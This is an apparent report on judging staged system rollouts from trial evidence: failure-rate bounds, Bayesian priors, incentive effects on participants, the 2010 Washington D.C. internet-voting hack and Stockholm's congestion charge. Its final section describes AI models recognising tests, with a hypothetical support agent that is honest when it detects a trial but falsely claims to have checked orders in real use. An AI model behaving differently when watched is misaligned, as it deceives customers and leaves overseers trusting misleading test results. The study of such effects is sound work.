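If the program fails on each call with probability *p*, and the calls are independent, it gets through *n* calls without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on *p*, statisticians look for the failure rate that would leave only a 5% chance of a clean trial:

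(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. After 1,000 clean calls the bound is 0.3%, and at that rate the next 10,000 calls would include about 30 wrong addresses. The true rate could be far lower, but the city can't use this trial to rule out 30 wrong addresses at the usual 95% standard. The 95% means that a program with a failure rate above the bound would fail at least once in 95% or more of such trials. It is not the probability that this program's rate is below 0.3%.

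Some of the clean records in earlier sections look like weak evidence by this measure. ERCOT's two closed-loop tests covered 48 dispatch runs, so even if the runs had been independent, the bound would be 6%, or about 17 bad runs a day. CrowdStrike had released four sets of attack patterns without trouble before the July file, and the exact equation for *n* = 4 gives a bound of 53%.

A trial can include a few failures and still support the same claim, but it has to be longer.

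| Claim, at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The stage gate suggested earlier for the invented city allowed one wrong address in 5,000 shadowed calls. If one occurs, the city can claim only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,050. To show that the rate is at most 1 in 5,000, it would need 15,000 calls without a wrong address.

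### Why the answer depends on the prior

The city wants to know how likely the next stage is to go well. To calculate that, it has to estimate how plausible each failure rate was before the trial. Statisticians call these estimates the prior distribution and use Bayes' theorem to update them with the trial's results.

Suppose the city starts with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean calls, the updated distribution has density (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging the chance of *m* more clean calls, (1 − *p*)ᵐ, over this distribution gives

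∫₀¹ (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

With *n* = 1,000 and *m* = 10,000, this is 1,001/11,001, or about 9%. If the city wanted a 95% chance of completing the next stage without failures, that stage could include at most 52 calls.

But a uniform prior implies that, before the trial, the city thought the program had an even chance of failing on more than half of its calls, which is a strange belief about an ambulance system. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to failure rates near 0 and 1. With the same trial data, it raises the estimated chance that the next stage has no failures from 9% to about 30%.

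The trial barely distinguishes between the failure rates that matter, so more arithmetic can't settle which figure is right. A program that fails once in 5,000 calls would pass the 1,000-call trial 82% of the time, and one that fails once in a million would pass it 99.9% of the time. Yet the first has a 14% chance of handling the next 10,000 calls without a failure, and the second has a 99% chance. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which kind of program the city thought it had before the trial.

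Uncertainty also matters when failures are common enough to count. If a system succeeds in 96 of 100 runs, the probability that its true success rate exceeds 95% is only 57%, assuming a uniform prior. A gate that requires a raw success rate of 95% would still pass it. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) compares gates based on the raw success rate with gates based on this kind of probability, using programs trained to control a landing. It finds that the raw-rate gate can be overconfident, especially when the result is close to the threshold.

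### Taking the least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a limited statement of prior belief, such as "I am 90% confident that this program fails on no more than one call in 10,000". An engineer may be able to defend such a statement, but few could defend a complete prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. The method considers every prior consistent with the statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim being assessed.

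Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove that the least favourable prior has a simple form. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is at most a target ε, and let *b* be the looser bound the assessor wants to claim. If the trial has no failures, the worst case puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above *b*. In other words, a good program is no better than its target, and a bad one is only slightly too bad, which gives it the best chance of slipping through. After *n* clean cases, confidence in the claim is at least

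θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

Suppose the city wants 95% confidence that the program fails on at most one call in 1,000, and its engineers were aiming for one in 10,000. The city needs about 830 calls without a failure if the engineers were 90% confident of meeting their target, and about 5,700 if they were only 10% confident. The rule of three requires 3,000 in both cases because it doesn't take the engineers' confidence into account.

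The conservative method can therefore require less testing than the rule of three. It is conservative about whatever the assessor hasn't specified, but it takes the 90% as given. For that figure, Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks and turned out to be free of safety faults after extensive use. The method can't support a claim stricter than ε, however long the clean trial lasts, because the assessor has given no reason to believe that the system is better than its target.

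### How fast the stages can grow

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) apply this reasoning to staged releases in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. They calculate the probability that the next period of operation will pass without a mishap, rather than estimating a failure rate. In the simplest version, the assessor supplies one number, *P*, the probability that the system has no design fault that could cause a mishap. If the system has such a fault, its failure rate could be anything, so they assume the worst value.

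That worst value is an intermediate failure rate, because the first 1,000 calls would almost certainly have exposed a program that fails on one call in ten, and a program that fails once in a million calls will probably get through the next 10,000. For a step from 1,000 calls to 10,000 with *P* = 0.9, the worst rate is about one failure in 4,000 calls. A program with that rate has a 78% chance of passing the trial but only an 8% chance of getting through the next stage. The overall chance of a clean next stage is still at least 93%, because the city was already fairly sure that the program had no such fault.

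The table gives the value of *P* the city would need before the trial, based on the figures Bishop and colleagues calculated and assuming 1,000 calls so far without a failure.

| Calls in the next stage | For a 90% chance of no mishap | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 3,000 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
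| 100,000 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Only the ratio of future to past operation matters. With *P* = 0.82 and a 95% requirement, each stage can be as large as all the previous ones together, so the stages could contain 1,000, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 calls. A tenfold step requires *P* = 0.93, and the failure-free trial then adds very little because it raises the city's confidence only from 93% to 95%. The faster the stages grow, the more the city has to rely on evidence from before the trial.

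A fault-free system never has a mishap caused by its design. So if *P* = 0.82 is right, the risk of such a mishap over all future stages together is at most 18%, even if there are many stages and each gate allows a 5% risk. If a mishap does reveal a design fault, the assumption behind *P* was false, and the calculation no longer supports any further growth.

As the number of users grows, they use up the future operation supported by a trial in less calendar time. Bishop and colleagues describe a hypothetical fleet of five self-driving vehicles for a restricted site, which runs without a mishap for 24 months, a total of 120 vehicle-months. With *P* = 0.92, this supports 95% confidence in five times as much future operation, or 600 vehicle-months. Five vehicles would take ten years to use that up. If the operator starts adding ten vehicles a month, they will use it up in about ten months. Adding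 three a month for the first year, and ten a month after that, always leaves at least 15 months before it runs out.

Nobody can plausibly claim that a self-driving car for public roads has no faults, so the researchers use the simple calculation only as an approximation for early tests. In their example, the operator is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most one in 100 million kilometres, and requires a 90% chance of no accident. It can then plan three times as much driving as it has completed. Starting with one test vehicle, it could run three in the second month and nine in the third. The approximation holds for about 100 vehicle-months. After that, even the acceptable accident rate adds noticeably to the risk.

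### Failures too rare to test for

In the best-known calculation of this kind, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked in 2016 how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, the cars would need to cover 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

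Aviation engineers had met the same problem. Regulators wanted the probability of a catastrophic failure to be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating that would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Bishop and colleagues explain that, for software, Western aviation regulators require evidence that the manufacturer followed approved development practices but don't require a statistical demonstration.

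Researchers have since disputed the implications of the RAND figure more than the figure itself. Zhao and colleagues showed that the required test distance depends on how much confidence in its cars' safety the manufacturer can justify before the road tests. A manufacturer that is 90% confident its cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one that is only 10% confident needs 476 million. A death during the tests quickly erases the benefit of high prior confidence. After one death, their conservative method requires 3.88 billion miles to support a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence. Starting from a uniform prior, the same claim requires 1.15 billion miles.

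The 69 million figure also depends on the 90% confidence, which seems hard to justify for a new kind of car. Expensive, carefully checked systems have turned out to be much worse than their builders believed. Bishop and colleagues mention the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose control software was certain to destroy it.

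*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) accepts that developers will have to decide under uncertainty, because only large-scale use can provide the data that would justify it. It proposes basing the decision on testing, engineering rigour, feedback after release and the company's safety culture together. This reasonably describes what a responsible developer would do, but the last three are much harder to turn into a gate criterion than a count of miles.

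The calculation by Bishop and colleagues is more useful at a gate because it is less ambitious. A developer may never be able to show beforehand that its cars meet the human fatality rate, but it may be able to show that next month's driving carries an acceptable risk. A developer also needs much less driving to set a bound on common harms. If minor collisions are a thousand times as frequent as deaths, the same arithmetic requires only a thousandth of the distance.

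### Cases that are not independent

All these formulas treat each case as a separate chance to fail. Suppose the city's 1,000 calls came in 50 batches of 20, and whatever makes the program fail on one call, such as an outdated map, makes it fail on the whole batch. The city then has only 50 independent observations. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 6%, and the next 10,000 calls could include nearly 600 failures instead of 30.

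*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens if the assessor merely suspects that the test cases are linked. It adds a second unknown to the model, the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. If this is higher than the overall failure rate, both failures and successes tend to cluster. In one example, an assessor is 75% confident that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. Tests without failures increase the assessor's confidence in that claim at first, but further ones eventually reduce it.

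A good system could produce a very long run without failures, but so could tests that are all easy or a checking process that misses failures. More clean tests of the same kind can't separate these explanations. If the system might be completely fault-free, confidence levels off rather than falling. An assessor who thinks there is a 70% chance of a fault-free system and a 10% chance of clustered results can't get beyond 87.5% confidence (0.7/0.8) in the worst case, no matter how many tests the system passes.

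A few isolated failures can help in this model, because they show that the tests can produce a failure and that somebody would notice it. The city could get some of this reassurance more easily by planting known errors among the recorded outputs and counting how many its reviewers catch. If they catch only half, the rule-of-three bound should double.

### Easier conditions than full use

A trial may contain too few difficult cases. Suppose difficult calls, such as those during a storm, make up 10% of normal work but only 1% of a quiet night-time trial. A trial of 1,000 calls without a failure then includes only ten difficult ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate for that group is 26%. In the next stage, 1,000 of the 10,000 calls are difficult, so up to 260 could fail. The overall figure of 0.3%, though correctly calculated, would have been badly misleading.

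The city could reduce the problem by setting a minimum number of calls for each kind of condition. This works only for conditions that somebody has thought to list. It also depends on the program behaving the same way in the trial as in full use, which is doubtful for an AI model that can recognise a test. In a shadow trial, some failures may go uncounted because nobody sees what would have happened if the program's choice had been followed.

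Operators sometimes know that conditions will change and want to reuse their old evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely in a city over the winter and will now operate there in summer. Difficult scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. An assessor is therefore 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and wants to claim that it fails in at most one in 1,000 in summer.

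With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence, the reported confidence is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899, after which more winter driving makes little difference. The 1,000 winter scenarios replace an estimated 120 or so summer ones.

The confidence figures seem too high. The method is supposed to give the lowest confidence that any permitted prior could produce. Without the winter evidence, the assessor could put 80% on a failure rate of one in 10,000 and 20% on a rate just above one in 1,000. This prior meets all the stated conditions and gives a confidence of 0.827. With the winter evidence, another permitted prior gives 0.847. On these assumptions, the winter evidence adds about two percentage points at most, not five or six.

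### Software that changes between stages

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much extra testing a manufacturer needs when it is not certain that a software change was harmless. Suppose one version of a self-driving car has completed the 69 million clean miles it needed. If the manufacturer is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no more miles. If the manufacturer is 99% certain, the new version needs another 19 million clean miles. At 80%, it needs 170 million, about two and a half times as many as the original needed.

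In the last result, the manufacturer seems worse off for having the old evidence because the two calculations start from different claims. The original requirement relied on 90% confidence that the first version met its target, whereas the manufacturer has claimed only 80% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the manufacturer can also justify direct confidence in the new version, it should include that in the calculation.

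Repeating a trial until it passes also weakens the evidence. A program with a failure rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of passing a 1,000-call trial. If the team responds to each failure with a repair that doesn't work and then starts again, the chance of at least one clean trial in five attempts is 23%. If the team reports only the last attempt, the board will think the evidence is much stronger than it is. Salako and Zhao note that testers of nuclear protection systems also take the system offline after a failure, repair it and start a new sequence of demands. That is sensible, but the record should include the abandoned sequences.

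### Records that don't say what kind of failure occurred

A dispatch program can send an ambulance nobody needed or fail to send one to a dying patient. If the log records both as "failure", the city loses information it needs. Salako and Muhammad measured the effect of recording both kinds of error together for the safety monitors described earlier, which can intervene unnecessarily or miss a real danger. In their example, the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor makes at most about one error in nine billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in a higher limit on the error rate.

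If the monitor makes no errors, ignoring the type of error has no effect, and all the methods require the same number of correct decisions. After one error, their requirements differ greatly. If the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who ignores the type of error needs roughly another ten billion correct decisions to restore the lost confidence, while one who takes it into account needs about ten trillion.

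In another version, no amount of further testing is enough, because the assessor has set a minimum for the total error rate but not for each type of error. The least favourable prior can then be one in which a good monitor never makes the type of error that has just occurred. That one error rules out a good monitor, so confidence drops to zero.

Few systems will make a trillion decisions in a trial, and the infinite result comes from an extreme prior that most engineers would reject. The results still show that an assessor can apply a conservative method to a vague log and reach an optimistic answer, because the method is conservative only for the evidence and model it is given. The type of each failure is easy to record at the time and may be impossible to reconstruct later.

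### What a gate can require

At 2,000 calls a day, the city needs two days to check for a failure rate of one in 1,000, and 15 days to check for one in 10,000. To show that fatal errors occur in no more than one call in a million, it would need three million calls without one, which would take just over four years. A gate can reasonably require trial evidence for the more common faults. It should specify the number of cases, how many must come from difficult conditions, what counts as a failure and which version of the software is being tested. If the team restarts the trial, the gate should also require the results of every attempt.

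For the rarest and most serious failures, most of the evidence has to come from the design. That evidence is easier to get if a simple, separate component can prevent the harm. Engineers may be able to examine every path through a short program that caps the dose from an infusion pump, but they could never do this for a large AI model. According to Bishop and colleagues, the United Kingdom's nuclear regulator requires a safety argument both to show that the developer produced the system well and to include independent checks such as statistical testing.

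Design evidence can be wrong as well. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where the assessment before operation was badly wrong, and argue that risk figures should include the chance of such a mistake. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) gave a hypothetical example in which 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident at most once in ten million flights, but the other 10% have one every 100 flights. A passenger on a new model then faces an accident risk of about one in 1,000 per flight, nearly all of it from the possibility that the certificate is wrong.

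Trials are very good at removing the risk from models that fail often. A model that crashes once in 100 flights has almost no chance of completing 1,000 safely, so after 1,000 clean flights the estimated risk falls to about one in seven million. But if the bad models crash only once in 10,000 flights, most of them would pass the same trial, so it reduces the estimated risk only from about ten in a million to nine in a million.

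Making the next stage smaller can make up for some of the weakness in the design evidence. If the city's engineers can justify only 50% confidence that the dispatch program has no dangerous fault, 1,000 calls without a failure are too few to support a stage of 10,000, but by Bishop and colleagues' calculation they support another 200.

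## What is lost when participants have nothing at stake

The calculations in the previous section assume that a system meets the same kinds of cases in a trial as in full use. People create many of those cases. They fill in the claims, make the offers and answer the alarms, and they may do so differently when a mistake costs them nothing. The argument runs as follows:

1. People's conduct depends partly on the consequences they expect.
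2. A consequence-limited trial removes some of those consequences.
3. So people may behave differently in the trial from how they will behave after go-live.

This is valid but weak, because "may" allows for no difference. An operator deciding whether to trust a trial needs to know roughly how large the difference is, and whether it makes the system look better or worse than it is.

### How much consequences matter

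People tend to overstate what they would pay for something when they don't have to pay for it, which economists call hypothetical bias. *The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) describes an experiment in which 31% of participants said they would buy a product such as a juicer or a calculator, but only 9% bought it when they had to hand over the money. *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) combined 29 experiments and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three on average.

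The typical gap is probably smaller. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, kept only studies that used the same method to obtain the hypothetical and real figures, which left 28 studies with 83 comparisons. The mean ratio of hypothetical to real values was 2.60, but the median was only 1.35, because a few extreme results (the largest was 25) pulled up the mean. They also found that List and Gallet's conclusion about the difference between paying for something and being paid to give it up depended on two extreme values from a single study. Schmidt and Bijmolt, in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, put the average bias at 21%, while Kanya et al. (2019) found a pooled ratio of 1.79.

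The gap also seems to grow with the sum involved. Murphy and colleagues' simplest model predicts a ratio of stated to actual payments of 1.84 when people say they would pay $7.18, the median in the data, and 2.59 when they say $26.55, the mean. They caution that nobody has a theory of why the bias occurs, and that their results change with the model used.

A billing clerk's situation in a trial is closer to experiments on how well people perform a task than to pricing a juicer. The results of those experiments are much more mixed. Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies that varied how much participants could earn. Higher pay made no difference to average behaviour in 27 of the entries they list, improved performance in 22 and worsened it in nine. The rest either had no standard of good performance or changed something else at the same time.

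Pay helped most with tasks that mainly require attention. People copying data from handwritten questionnaires onto machine-readable forms did more work and made fewer mistakes when they could earn a bonus, and the size of the bonus made no difference. Pay did little for tasks that were very easy or very hard, and it could also make performance worse. In one experiment, participants received a formula that predicted with 70% accuracy which students would win honours. Those with money at stake tended to abandon the formula for their own judgement, and did slightly worse than those without.

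Even where paying participants did not change the average result, it often made results less variable, probably because fewer people gave careless answers. This could matter a great deal in a trial of a connected system. For example, a company that enters an absurd price in a mock electricity market can distort the results for everyone.

Very large rewards improve performance surprisingly little. *Experimental methods*, a 2026 review by Gneezy, describes a study in Nairobi that offered some participants more than a month's pay. They spent about 40% longer on each problem, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all.

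Nearly all this evidence concerns people who could gain money. Camerer and Hogarth explain that they could not tell whether losses work differently from gains, because university ethics committees strongly object to making participants lose money. A penalty waiver removes a loss, so laboratory evidence about losses would be the most useful here, but it is also the scarcest.

### Which way the results err

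Few trials remove every consequence. If a city waives its fines for late ambulances, a crew that arrives late may still lose a patient, and the ambulance company may still lose its reputation. A trial can also add consequences, because managers are watching and have made the launch date depend on the result. The city therefore has to consider separately what each group of participants could gain or lose.

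| What changes in the trial | Effect on conduct | Likely error in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost nothing | People take less care | The system looks worse, unless people also stop checking its output |
| Taking part is optional | Keen, well-prepared people come forward | The system looks better |
| There is no money to make | People have little reason to exploit loopholes | The system looks better |
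| There is nothing to steal | Criminals stay away or keep quiet | The system looks better |
| Managers are watching | Staff take unusual care | The system looks better |

Low effort is the least dangerous of these when it only adds errors, because it delays a sound system rather than letting an unsound one through. It may explain some of the mistakes in Medicare's test claims, since those mistakes cost the billing office nothing, but nobody measured this. However, participants who don't care about the result may also fail to notice when the system calculates a payment wrongly, leaving the fault unreported.

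Medicare's testers were also volunteers. Camerer and Hogarth warn that people who volunteer for experiments are likely to be unusually motivated already, so results may not carry over to people who have no choice. Suppose 200 of 1,000 clinics volunteer for a trial and make errors on 1% of their claims, while the other 800 would make errors on 3%. The trial will show an error rate of 1%, but the rate after go-live will be 2.6%. Testing more claims from the same volunteers would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. The operator needs to require some reluctant clinics to take part, or at least find out how they differ from the volunteers.

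It is harder to prevent participants from taking unusual care during a trial. The companies in the closed-loop tests in Texas had far more support than they would get on an ordinary day. The tests therefore showed that the companies could follow the new instructions with help at hand, but gave less assurance that they could do so on a night shift six months later. A longer trial reduces the problem, because staff get used to being watched and the organisation can't keep its best people on the project indefinitely.

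### Strategies that people save for later

In Texas, the rule that companies submit aligned offers left them little room for strategy during the closed-loop tests. Even in a trial with free offers, a trader who noticed that the software overpaid for a certain pattern of offers would do better to say nothing until go-live. Using the pattern in the trial would earn nothing and might lead the operator to fix the fault.

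The operator of a mock market can learn whether traders understand the rules and can submit valid offers, but can't infer from their good behaviour that the rules are hard to exploit, because traders who find a loophole can save it for the real market. Camerer and Hogarth found that higher stakes usually left average behaviour in laboratory auctions and bargaining games much the same. That finding may not apply to mock markets, since participants in those experiments had no later, richer market in which to use what they had discovered.

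People can also be less cautious when they have nothing at stake. Gneezy describes an experiment in which people chose between safer and riskier lotteries. Participants became considerably more cautious when the researchers multiplied real prizes by 20, 50 or 90, but multiplying imaginary prizes had little effect. A company might therefore offer a battery's whole capacity in a mock market but hold some back in the real one.

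### Attackers at a mock election

In 2010, somebody attacked a mock election, although by the same reasoning nobody should bother when the votes don't count. Washington, D.C. had built a website through which overseas voters could return their ballots in that November's election. Before opening it to them, the city held the mock election and invited the public to try to break in.

Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues (2012), in *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System*, describe how their team from the University of Michigan attacked the system. The software was open source, and after a few hours of reading it they found a mistake in the code that encrypted uploaded ballots. The server put the name of each uploaded file into a command and ran it. The programmers had enclosed the name in double quotation marks, which don't stop the server from carrying out instructions hidden in the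 name. The team could make the server do almost anything by uploading a file whose name contained an instruction.

Within 48 hours of the site's opening, they had near-complete control. They replaced every ballot already on the server with one of their own and altered the software to do the same to later ballots. The server had kept unencrypted copies, so they could also work out how nearly everyone had voted. They made the page that thanked voters play their university's fight song.

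About 36 hours passed before officials took the servers down. They learned of the attack from a mailing list, where someone had asked what tune the site played for successful voters. The intrusion detection system missed the attack because it couldn't read the encrypted connections that carried it. The city abandoned online ballot return for the November election, although overseas voters could still download a blank ballot and post it back.

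The staff's conduct casts doubt on the idea that people take unusual care when they know they are being watched. They had invited anyone to attack the system that week, and they still missed an attack. They had also left a default password on a device that gave access to network equipment, and an encryption key that anyone could read in the published code. They might have been more careful with real votes, but the test was due to end only three days before real voting began, so they would have had little time to change.

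The trial also failed to stay separate from real systems. On the test server, the team found a 937-page file of letters to real voters, with the credentials they would need in the real election. Anyone else who had broken in could have voted in those voters' place. The team also captured passwords for switches and routers that weren't meant to be part of the trial but were destined for the city's core network.

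### Would criminals have come?

The Michigan team had a lot at stake in the trial, though not the election result. J. Alex Halderman, the computer scientist who led the team, wrote in Princeton CITP's *Hacking the D.C. Internet Voting Pilot* that he and other researchers had been urging governments to hold open tests like this one. A successful attack would support their warnings about Internet voting and give them something to publish, whereas the same attack on the real election would have been a crime. The trial therefore gave them more incentive to break in than the real election would have.

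Someone who wanted to change the result in November would have seen things differently. Let *V* be the value to an attacker of changing a real election, *q* the chance that a secret method still works on the day, and *C* the expected cost of being caught. If revealing the method in the trial brings a reward *B* and leads to a repair, the attacker gains from revealing it only if

*B* > *qV* − *C*.

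An academic who would never tamper with an election has an expected net gain of zero or less from a real attack, so a little recognition is enough reward for taking part in a trial. Suppose a criminal expects $1 million from a successful attack, has a 50% chance of success and faces an expected cost of $100,000. The reward would have to exceed $400,000, and the mock election offered a criminal nothing.

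A criminal might still have used the trial to practise. The Michigan team deleted most of the traces of its attack, and officials later told the team that they had noticed nothing until they came across the song it had added. An intruder who wanted to stay hidden would not have added a song, and the city could then have recorded a successful trial and opened the site to voters after the attacker had already tested a method.

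A break-in is therefore much stronger evidence than the absence of one. If the city thinks there is a probability *h* that the system has a serious hole, and a probability *r* that someone would find and report such a hole during the trial, then after a trial with no reports the probability of a hole is

*h*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *hr*).

If the probability of a hole, *h*, starts at 50%, a trial with a 90% chance of exposing a hole lowers *h* to about 9% when it finds nothing. If the chance of exposing one is only 20%, *h* falls to 44%, which hardly justifies running the trial.

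The Washington voting site might well have passed its trial if one team had been busy that week. Halderman (2010), in *J. Alex Halderman Testimony to D.C. City Council on Internet Voting Hack*, said that as far as he knew, his was the only team seriously testing the site's security. The server's logs contained only a handful of simple, failed attempts by other testers. Wolchok and colleagues suspect that people stayed away because the city announced the start date three days in advance and left testers' legal protection unclear.

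Even real use may not show whether anyone has attacked a system. In a 2015 state election in New South Wales, Australia, the online voting system had a flaw that would have let outsiders change votes. Its operators repaired it partway through voting, but nobody knows whether anyone had already exploited it. The last seat in the upper house was decided by 3,177 votes, a small fraction of the number cast online before the repair.

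### A charge that drivers expected to end

Participants can have real money at stake and still behave differently because they know the trial will end. Stockholm tested a congestion charge from 3 January to 31 July 2006. On weekdays, drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor, depending on the time of day, each time they crossed a line around the inner city, up to 60 kronor a day. Residents would then vote on whether to keep the charge.

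A seven-month charge gives people little reason to change their car, job or home. If such changes reduce driving, the trial would underestimate the effect of a permanent charge. But drivers might also put up with a crowded bus for a few months but not for years, in which case the trial would overestimate it. The vote also gave drivers who opposed the charge a reason to keep driving, in the hope that the charge would appear to fail.

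Traffic across the line fell by about 22% during the trial. It rose again when charging stopped, though not quite to its old level. The city voted narrowly in favour of the charge, which became permanent in August 2007. Over the next few years, traffic remained roughly 18% to 20% below its 2005 level.

The trial therefore predicted the permanent effect well, and if anything slightly overestimated it. The comparison is imperfect because the city ran extra buses during the trial, and its population grew afterwards, which would have increased traffic with or without a charge. Drivers also made at least one long-term change that weakened the charge's effect. Alternative-fuel cars were exempt at first, and their share of traffic grew once people knew the charge would stay. Few people would buy a car to avoid seven months of charges, so the trial could not have shown how popular this exemption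 would become.

Stockholm's result suggests that everyday habits, such as how people travel to work, can respond to a temporary measure much as they do to a permanent one. There is less reason to expect this when people have to invest before they can respond. If a city waives fines for six months, an ambulance company may wait until the waiver is about to expire to hire more crews.

### When removing the stakes helps

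Penalties encourage people to avoid mistakes, but also to hide them. American aviation has separated reporting from punishment since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports of errors and near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. NASA has no power to punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does, pays for the system and has agreed not to use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes.

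A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can also usually avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of it in another way. The system has collected more than two million reports, which suggests that people report more when it is safe. But there is no comparable group of pilots without protection, so we can't tell how much of the reporting is due to the protection. We also can't tell from the reports how common an error is, because nobody knows how many people didn't report it.

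Waiving penalties during a trial can make participants more willing to report mistakes. If the city fines a company for a late ambulance, the company has a reason to blame the traffic. Without the fine, it can admit that the crew misread the new screen, and the city can redesign the screen. For a trial meant to find faults, honest reports may be more useful than perfectly realistic incentives.

Waiving fines makes error counts hard to interpret. Suppose crews make 100 mistakes a month when fines apply and report 30 of them. Under a waiver they become a little careless and make 120, but report 96. The city sees more than three times as many mistakes, although the true number has risen by only a fifth. If it then restores the fines and reports fall back to 30, it may wrongly conclude that the crews have learned to use the system. As with the traffic cameras, the city should measure the error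 rate by checking a random sample.

### Restoring some of the stakes

A bounty for each serious fault reported can attract more honest testers. On the figures above, it would have to be enormous to persuade a criminal who already has a working method to report it. But it increases the chance that someone else finds the same hole first, which makes the criminal's secret less valuable. Money alone is unlikely to be enough. Wolchok and colleagues recommend announcing such a test well in advance and giving participants firm legal protection. They also defend giving testers the source code, since a determined attacker could probably obtain it anyway. The operator has to leave time for repairs too, which Washington's schedule did not.

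Small real payments are a promising way to get ordinary participants to pay attention, because in Camerer and Hogarth's review, going from no reward to a small one mattered more often than going from a small reward to a large one. But in an experiment by Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, people who received a very small payment for correct answers to IQ questions did worse than people who received nothing. A clinic testing a billing system out of goodwill might react the same way to an offer of ten cents a claim. Practice may be cheaper than raising payments, since Camerer and Hogarth estimate that one session of experience improves performance about as much as doubling or tripling the reward.

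In a market trial, the operator could raise the stakes by settling a random sample of the trading with real money. Suppose companies trade in a mock market for 100 hours, and the operator then draws one hour to settle. A company that makes a $50,000 mistake in any one hour faces an expected loss of $500, but it has to treat every hour as the one that might count. Camerer and Hogarth think paying for a random selection of choices works about as well as paying a smaller amount for each, at least when the choices are simple, though they want more careful research. The rules have to be easy to understand. In an experiment Gneezy cites on a payment scheme designed to reward honest estimates, explaining the incentives to participants pushed their error rate above 40%.

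Waivers can exclude bad faith. The FAA's, for example, covers only inadvertent violations. Such an exclusion gives a company some reason not to ignore calls when it knows the fines are suspended. But if managers decide afterwards what counts as bad faith, cautious people will keep their mistakes to themselves, and the waiver will lose much of its purpose. The FAA's ten-day deadline is easier to apply, because a pilot can know in advance whether a report will meet it. The city could similarly promise to waive any fine for a late ambulance if the company reports the cause within two days and its account is consistent with the dispatch log.

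None of these measures fully restores the incentives of live use, so the city could also bring back the penalties in stages. It might waive all fines while it looks for faults, charge a quarter of each fine for the next month, and then charge full fines in one district before go-live. If random checks find that the crews' error rate and the companies' staffing barely change as the fines return, the earlier results are probably a fair guide to how crews and companies will behave. If either changes sharply, the city should repeat the most important tests with the fines in force.

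## AI systems that can tell a trial from real use

An ambulance crew may take less care when nobody can fine it, but ordinary dispatch software runs the same way whether or not fines apply. An AI model, like the crew, might behave differently when there are no consequences, because if its input contains signs of a test, it can use them like any other information. A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness.

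It makes a trial misleading about safety if three premises hold:

1. The model can distinguish the trial from real use.
2. Its conduct depends on that distinction.
3. The difference in conduct matters for safety.

The evidence is strongest for the first premise and most mixed for the second.

### What recognition does to the results

Suppose a company tests a customer-support agent that, in real use, tells 1% of customers it has checked their order when it hasn't. During the trial, the agent recognises 90% of the cases as tests and is honest in all of those. In the other 10% it misbehaves at its usual rate, so the rate in the trial is

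0.10 × 1% = 0.1%.

The probability that the agent makes no false claims in 1,000 cases is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it had recognised none of the cases, the probability would have been 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

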